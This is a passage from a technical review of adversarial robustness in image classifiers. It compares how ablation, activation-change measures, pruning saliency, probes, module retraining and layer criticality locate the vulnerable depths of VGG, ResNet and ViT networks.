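Accuracy under attack is highest with the module in block 4 and lowest with it in block 2, a difference of 8.6 points, but the ratio in the last column is the same for both. Suppressing channels in block 2 lowered the network's clean accuracy, and its adversarial accuracy fell roughly in proportion. A steep fall in adversarial accuracy when an early layer of VGG-19 is ablated could have the same cause, even if that layer is no more vulnerable than the others.

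## Why the deepest layers can be sensitive and yet survive ablation

In the VGG-19 that Sterneck and colleagues tested, layers 18 to 20 were exceptions to the link between ANS and the effect of ablation. They had high ANS because FGSM and PGD both changed their activations strongly, but pruning them generally left accuracy unchanged. The layer numbers include pooling layers, so these are the last three of the sixteen convolutions, and each has 2,048 activations.

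The result can't hold when a layer is completely ablated, because that brings accuracy to 10% in a chain of layers like this one. When Sterneck and colleagues write that accuracy stays the same "when the convolutional layer is pruned", they must mean that many but not all of its units are silent.

Attacks change the deepest layers a lot, yet the network tolerates the loss of many of their units. At least four explanations are possible, but none accounts for both facts.

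| Explanation | Accounts for high ANS? | Accounts for the flat curve? | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late layers add little to accuracy | No | Only with redundancy | A simple classifier trained on layer 17 does nearly as well as the whole network |
| Late layers contain spare copies | No | Yes | Accuracy stays level until few units remain, then drops |
| The change comes from earlier layers | Yes | No | Layers 18 to 20 hardly enlarge the relative change they receive |
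| The ANS formula lacks a division | Yes | No | The late peak disappears after dividing by the length of the clean activations |

### Do the late layers add little?

Sterneck and colleagues favour the explanation in the table's first row. They believe that later layers mostly learn high-level features, which contribute less to accuracy than the simpler features of earlier layers. The meaning of "contribute less" is unclear here because the layers run in sequence, so every correct answer depends on layer 20's output as much as on layer 4's. The most natural reading is that layer 17 already separates the ten categories well and the next three layers improve that separation only a little. A researcher could check this by training a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum per category, on layer 17's activations. An accuracy close to the full network's 93.7% would support the explanation.

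Even then, the ablation curve would not have to be flat. Suppose layers 18 to 20 copied layer 17's activations unit for unit. They would add nothing, but silencing half of layer 18 would do as much damage as silencing half of layer 17. The curve for layer 18 would be gradual only if the information in layer 17 were redundant enough to survive the loss of half its units.

High-level features are not always dispensable. The middle of these three layers was apparently one of the two most damaging to ablate in the ImageNet VGG-19 of Meyes and colleagues. Their network had to distinguish 1,000 categories instead of ten, which may have left less room for spare copies of features.

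### Spare capacity in the late layers

The last pooling layer of the CIFAR-10 VGG-19 outputs 512 numbers, which the final linear layer turns into ten class scores. The predicted class depends only on the differences between these scores, and nine differences determine the rest. A change to the 512 numbers can therefore affect the prediction only through nine weighted combinations of them. If each combination draws on many units with overlapping information, the network can lose most of those units and still classify correctly. Doimo and colleagues found this kind of overlap in the last hidden layer of a residual network for CIFAR-10.

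Pruning experiments show how sparse the late layers can be. Lee, Kim and Ro (2022), in *Masking Adversarial Damage*, adversarially trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, removed 90% of its weights and trained the rest for 60 more epochs. Clean accuracy went from 81.3% to 81.4%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.9% to 45.1%.

The network started with 14.7 million weights, of which the last three convolutions hold 7.1 million in the standard design. Only about 1.5 million weights remained in the whole network. Even if all of them were in those three layers, the layers would have lost nearly four-fifths of their weights. The remaining weights were trained further, so this shows that thin late layers can learn the task, but not that the discarded weights were copies of the others.

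Lee and colleagues chose the weights to remove by estimating each one's "adversarial saliency", roughly its effect on the loss for attacked pictures. They first search for a mask $m^*$, a list with a number between 0 and 1 for every weight. Multiplying the network's weights $w$ by the mask should make the network classify a given attacked picture correctly. The total saliency is then

$$\Delta L=\tfrac12\,\big[w\odot(1-m^*)\big]^{T} H\,\big[w\odot(1-m^*)\big]$$

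The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so $w\odot(1-m^*)$ is the part of each weight that the mask removes. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The formula estimates how much the loss rises when the weights move from their masked values, where the loss is low, back to their original ones. Lee and colleagues divide this estimated rise among the weights and average over many images.

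In VGG-16, saliency peaked in the initial layers on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, which seems to agree with Sterneck and colleagues that early layers matter more. But the peak could come largely from early layers having far fewer weights, because saliency is measured for each weight separately. The first convolution has 1,728 weights, while each of the last three has 2.36 million. If the first and last convolutions had the same total saliency, the average weight in the first would have 1,365 times as much as the average weight in the last.

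Lee and colleagues also removed 90% of the weights at random. After retraining, the network had 70.5% clean accuracy and 39.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, both much lower than when they removed weights by saliency. Random removal takes the same fraction of weights from every layer, including the small early ones, whereas removal by saliency should mostly spare those. The difference suggests that the spare capacity is mainly in the late layers.

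The saliency measure seems to be good at finding dispensable weights but poor at ranking the others. When Lee and colleagues removed the most salient weights first, the results were 69.6% and 38.7%, hardly worse than with random removal. With 99% of the weights removed, this order gave slightly higher accuracy under AutoAttack than random removal did (30.1% against 28.4%).

Redundancy explains a flat ablation curve, but it doesn't explain why attacks change the late layers so much, because copying every unit in a layer doesn't change divided ANS.

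### Is the high ANS an artefact of the formula?

Sterneck and colleagues don't divide ANS by the magnitude of the activations, so large activations alone could have produced the late peak. Layer size can't explain the peak, because layer 19 has only 2,048 activations and layer 7 has 16,384. For the two layers to have the same ANS, the typical change per activation would have to be 2.8 times as large in layer 19.

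The precisions in *QUANOS* allow a partial check, because Panda derived them from divided ANS. A layer that starts with 16 bits and keeps $k$ of them must have had

$$\mathrm{ANS}\approx\frac{16-k}{16}$$

to within about 0.03, the error from rounding to whole bits. Applying this to the seventeen entries that Panda lists for VGG-19 gives the following values.

| Entries in Panda's list | Bits | Approximate divided ANS |
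|---|---|---|
| C1 to C3 | 9, 4, 5 | 0.44, 0.75, 0.69 |
| C4 to C6 | 3, 3, 3 | 0.81, 0.81, 0.81 |
| C7 to C10 | 4, 2, 4, 6 | 0.75, 0.88, 0.75, 0.63 |
| C11 to C14 | 9, 8, 9, 7 | 0.44, 0.50, 0.44, 0.56 |
| C15 to C17 | 3, 2, 2 | 0.81, 0.88, 0.88 |

The last three values are as high as those near the early peak, even though this version of ANS divides by the clean activations. Zhang and colleagues also divided by them, and their sensitivity ratio still rose towards the last convolution of a VGG-16. So a missing division is probably not the main reason for the late peak.

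One weakness of this inference is that Panda measured these values after about 30 of the 210 training epochs, so they describe a partly trained network. Another is that the list has one entry too many, and it is unclear which one. If the extra entry is the last, layers 18 to 20 correspond to C14, C15 and C16, with values of 0.56, 0.81 and 0.88. If it comes earlier, they correspond to C15, C16 and C17. In both cases the last two convolutions have a divided ANS of at least about 0.8. The listed precisions also average 4.88 bits, slightly less than the 4.95 that Panda gives, which is another sign of an error in the list.

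A more serious difficulty is that the bit widths imply the last layers were at least as sensitive as layers 4 to 10, for which Panda reports by far the highest ANS. Perhaps the late peak in this network shrank during training. Sterneck and colleagues did find a late peak in a fully trained network, but they used the undivided formula. Computing both versions of ANS on the same trained network would resolve this.

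### Change that arrives from earlier layers

Because ANS accumulates the effects of all the layers up to that point, dividing a layer's ANS by that of the previous layer better shows what the layer itself adds. In Panda's list, divided ANS rises 86% between C13 and C15, from 0.44 to 0.81. It rises only 8% from C15 to C17, to 0.88, and most of that could be rounding. The last two entries therefore have the highest values in the list, together with C8, but add little to the relative change they receive.

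The change doesn't simply pile up from layer to layer, because ANS falls by half between C8 and C11 before it rises again. One likely reason for the late rise is the attacker's goal. The attack adjusts the pixels to raise the loss at the output. If it succeeds, the picture's activations in the last layers must have moved far enough for the final sums to favour another category. For clean and attacked activations of equal length at an angle $\theta$,

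$$\mathrm{ANS}=\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$$

so a value of 0.88 corresponds to an angle of about 52 degrees. Activations at right angles to the original ones would give 1.41. High ANS near the output is thus what one would expect from almost any successful attack, whichever layers made it possible.

The most plausible account of layers 18 to 20 is that earlier layers pass them a large change, which makes ANS high, while spare units within each layer keep the ablation curve flat. Nobody seems to have tested this combination of explanations directly. On one trained VGG-19, a researcher could measure the relative change entering and leaving each of the three layers, then compare ablating units at random with ablating them in order of importance. Ablating the most important units first should do little damage at the start if the layers contain many duplicate units, but a lot if they rely on a few units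 among many idle ones.

### Where an attack changes the answer

Probes show more directly what happens to an attacked image at each depth. A probe is a small classifier trained on one layer's activations while the network stays fixed. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, attached linear probes throughout a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet and finetuned on CIFAR-10. They then attacked the network's final classification of 128 images with an epsilon of 8/255.

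The attack lowered the accuracy of the probes only slightly, except in the very last layers. The probability of the attacker's target category also rose only there. At most depths, a linear classifier could still identify a dog from the activations for an attacked picture of one. This shows that the information was present, but not that the network used it. Here the later layers evidently failed to use it, since the final answer was wrong.

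This measures where one particular attack becomes decisive, and the late layers stand out. It doesn't show that the earlier layers are robust. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked the probes themselves, at several layers from 0 to 53, using 512 images. Each attack reduced its target probe's accuracy to zero. The damage was mostly local, so an attack on an early probe hardly affected the middle and late ones. The middle layers had survived the original attack because it had a different target.

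Fort and Lakshminarayanan then tried to use these differences as a defence by combining the predictions of the probes at all depths. In a ResNet152 with no other protection, the last layer alone lost its accuracy under attack at an epsilon of around 3/255. The combined probes still had some accuracy at 5/255, which is below the standard limit of 8/255. An attacker can evidently find changes that mislead many depths at once, but needs a larger epsilon to do so.

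Vision transformers show a similar build-up. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* measured the cosine similarity between the class tokens of 500 ImageNet pictures and those of their attacked versions in ViT-Base, which has twelve layers numbered from 0 to 11. The class token is the list of numbers from which the network predicts the category. Similarity stayed high in layers 0 to 2, fell gradually in layers 3 to 8 and dropped sharply in layers 9 to 11. In those last layers, the attacked picture's token also became more like that of the attacker's target picture. The attack was designed to match the target's final token, which partly explains these late changes.

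The same study looked for "adversarial neurons", which are among the most important few per cent for the attacked picture but not for the clean one. It measured a neuron's importance by multiplying its activation by its gradient and summing the products over the picture's patches. The share of adversarial neurons was low in layers 0 to 2 and reached 30 to 40% in the middle layers. It peaked at 60 to 70% in the late layers for the top 2% of neurons, then fell in the last one or two layers.

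The defence multiplies the activations of adversarial neurons by a small factor, 0.1 in the main tests. It works when applied only to the first layer but not when applied only to the late layers, even though the attack changes the activations of the early layers very little. A researcher who chose layers by the size of the change, as ANS does, would have started with the late layers.

### Where training can remove the weakness

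Another way to compare depths is to retrain part of a network and see whether it becomes robust. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided VGG and ResNet networks into six modules, placing the boundaries where the feature maps shrink. They trained a network on clean images, reset some modules to random weights and retrained only those modules adversarially. They also did the opposite, retraining modules of an adversarially trained network on clean images. In most experiments, they split the network at one point and retrained everything before or after it.

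For CIFAR-10, the adversarial training used seven steps of PGD at 8/255. The test used 200 steps against the finished network, so the attacker could adapt to the retrained modules. Networks became robust only if their early modules had been trained on attacked images, and retraining only the late modules did not make them robust. In an adversarially trained network, retraining just the first two modules on clean images removed the robustness but barely changed clean accuracy.

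Siddiqui and Breuel also moved the split through a ResNet-18 one layer at a time. Robustness increased as they retrained more layers from the start of the network, with the largest gain from the first layer, and levelled off after about seven. The early layers' contribution was cumulative, so this experiment doesn't identify one weak layer. They also tried every combination of modules in the same network to check whether mixing early and late modules would do better than a single split, and found that the early modules were still essential.

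The early layers were less dominant on ImageNet, where Siddiqui and Breuel used a ResNet-50, a form of adversarial training that takes less compute, and an epsilon of 4/255. They found that the middle modules also mattered, so their conclusion that retraining only the early layers is "both necessary and sufficient" for robustness is too strong for large pictures with many categories. They suggest that the middle modules mattered because larger objects require later layers, whose units respond to a wider area of the picture, and because most of the weights are in the later modules.

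Resetting single layers without retraining gave less clear evidence. Siddiqui and Breuel found that resetting early layers in a ResNet-50 tended to increase accuracy under attack. In an ordinary network, the increase may be due only to the floor effect or gradient masking.

They also plotted clean and attacked activations with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a plane while keeping close neighbours together. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the two sets differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. Two other plotting methods gave the same pattern. Attacked pictures therefore produced late activations unlike those of clean pictures, rather than just taking on those of a normal picture from another category, which can also make ANS high near the output. Adversarial training brought the two sets much closer together.

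### Layers that enlarge the change

Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, try to separate what a layer adds from what it receives. They define the weakness of layer $i$ as

$$W_i=\frac{1}{N_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\lVert F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)\rVert_2\Big]$$

where $F_i(x)$ is the list of the layer's activations for picture $x$ and $N_i$ is their number. The layer's criticality is the ratio to the layer before:

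$$C_i=\frac{W_i}{W_{i-1}}$$

One PGD attack on the final output is used for all layers, because searching for the worst change separately at each layer would be slow.

The CLAT method starts with a network that has had 50 epochs of adversarial training. It then trains only the most critical layers, about 5% of the total, for another 50 epochs and freezes the rest. The training loss includes a penalty on the change in those layers' activations. Every ten epochs, CLAT recomputes criticality and may switch to different layers. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.03.

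| Second half of training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, ordinary adversarial training | 81.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |
| Most critical layers, updated every ten epochs | 83.8% | 59.5% | 49.5% |
| Random layers | 79.0% | 51.4% | 40.3% |

Choosing layers by criticality was clearly better than choosing them at random, although part of that comparison is unreliable. The CIFAR-100 figures for ResNet-18 with critical layers are identical to those given elsewhere for VGG-19, and differ from the other figures for ResNet-18. When Gopal and colleagues kept the same critical layers throughout training, accuracy was 54.2% under PGD and 46.1% under AutoAttack, no better than ordinary adversarial training. They regard criticality as an inherent property of the architecture, because the initial rankings were nearly the same on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But the benefit disappeared when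 the choice of layers was fixed, which suggests that a layer stops being critical once it has been trained enough.

The five most critical layers of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 were 9, 11, 5, 3 and 1, in that order. CLAT trained only one layer at a time. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 40.4% to 41.7%, and clean accuracy from 78.4% to 79.9%. On CIFAR-100, the five most critical were 8, 13, 5, 3 and 1. If these numbers count convolutions alone, neither list includes any of the last three convolutions. That fits the explanation that layers 18 to 20, in the numbering of Sterneck and colleagues, have high ANS mainly because of the input they receive.

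The formula may have favoured some of the listed layers. As with the measure that Yoon and colleagues used, dividing by the number of activations $N$ makes the weakness proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ when every activation changes equally. The third, fifth and ninth convolutions come straight after pooling layers and have half as many activations as the convolution before, so their criticality would be 1.41 even if the attack changed every activation in the network equally. The thirteenth has a quarter as many, which would give it a criticality of 2. The first layer has no predecessor, so Gopal and colleagues use its weakness instead of a ratio, which puts it on a different scale from the rest. Four of the five layers on each list could be there partly because of these effects.

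The fine-tuning results show directly whether training the chosen layers helps, so they don't depend on whether the index measures amplification fairly. They support using criticality to choose layers during adversarial training. They are weaker evidence about depth, because the chosen layers in VGG-19 range from the first convolution to the eleventh on one dataset and to the thirteenth on the other.

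### How early and late answers can both be right

The experiments give different answers about depth largely because they measure different things.

| Test | Sense in which a layer "matters" | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Random ablation by Sterneck and colleagues | The network needs the layer's units and has few substitutes in the same layer | Early layers |
| ANS | An attack moves the layer's activations far | Early and last layers of VGG-19 |
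| Saliency by Lee and colleagues | Single weights strongly affect the loss under attack | Early layers |
| Probes by Fort and Lakshminarayanan | The attacked picture starts to look like the wrong category | Last layers |
| Retraining by Siddiqui and Breuel | Training the layer can make the network robust | Early layers, and middle ones on ImageNet |
| Criticality by Gopal and colleagues | The layer enlarges the change it receives | Layers at several depths |
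| Neutralising neurons in ViT-Base | Reducing the attack's effect there restores the answer | Early layers |

Fort and Lakshminarayanan could still read the right category from the middle layers of an attacked network, but Siddiqui and Breuel found that retraining the late layers did not produce robust networks. These results seem to conflict because new late layers should also be able to read the category from the middle layers. They differ because the first attack targeted the network's final output and barely reduced the accuracy of the middle-layer probes, whereas Siddiqui and Breuel attacked each retrained network afresh. New late layers on top of frozen early ones are in effect a more elaborate probe, and an attack aimed at a probe reduced its accuracy to zero.

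Later layers cannot always correct for changes an attacker causes in an early layer. Suppose an early layer has two activations, and a clean cat picture gives (4, 1) while a clean dog picture gives (1, 4). By changing the pixels within the limit, an attacker can move each activation up or down by as much as 2, which is enough to turn both pictures into (2.5, 2.5). The later layers then receive the same input for both pictures and must give them the same label, so at least one answer is wrong. If retraining the early layer reduces the maximum change from 2 to 1, the cat's first activation is always at least 3 and the dog's is at most 2, so the later layers can tell them apart.

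How far an attacker can move the activations at a given layer depends only on the allowed pixel changes and the layers up to that point. Retraining later layers cannot reduce that distance, so early layers have a special role in making a network robust. Later layers can still fail to use the separation between classes that remains. This may be why Wang could gain about two points by replacing only the final step of an already robust network, while Siddiqui and Breuel gained so little by retraining late layers on top of early layers that were not robust.
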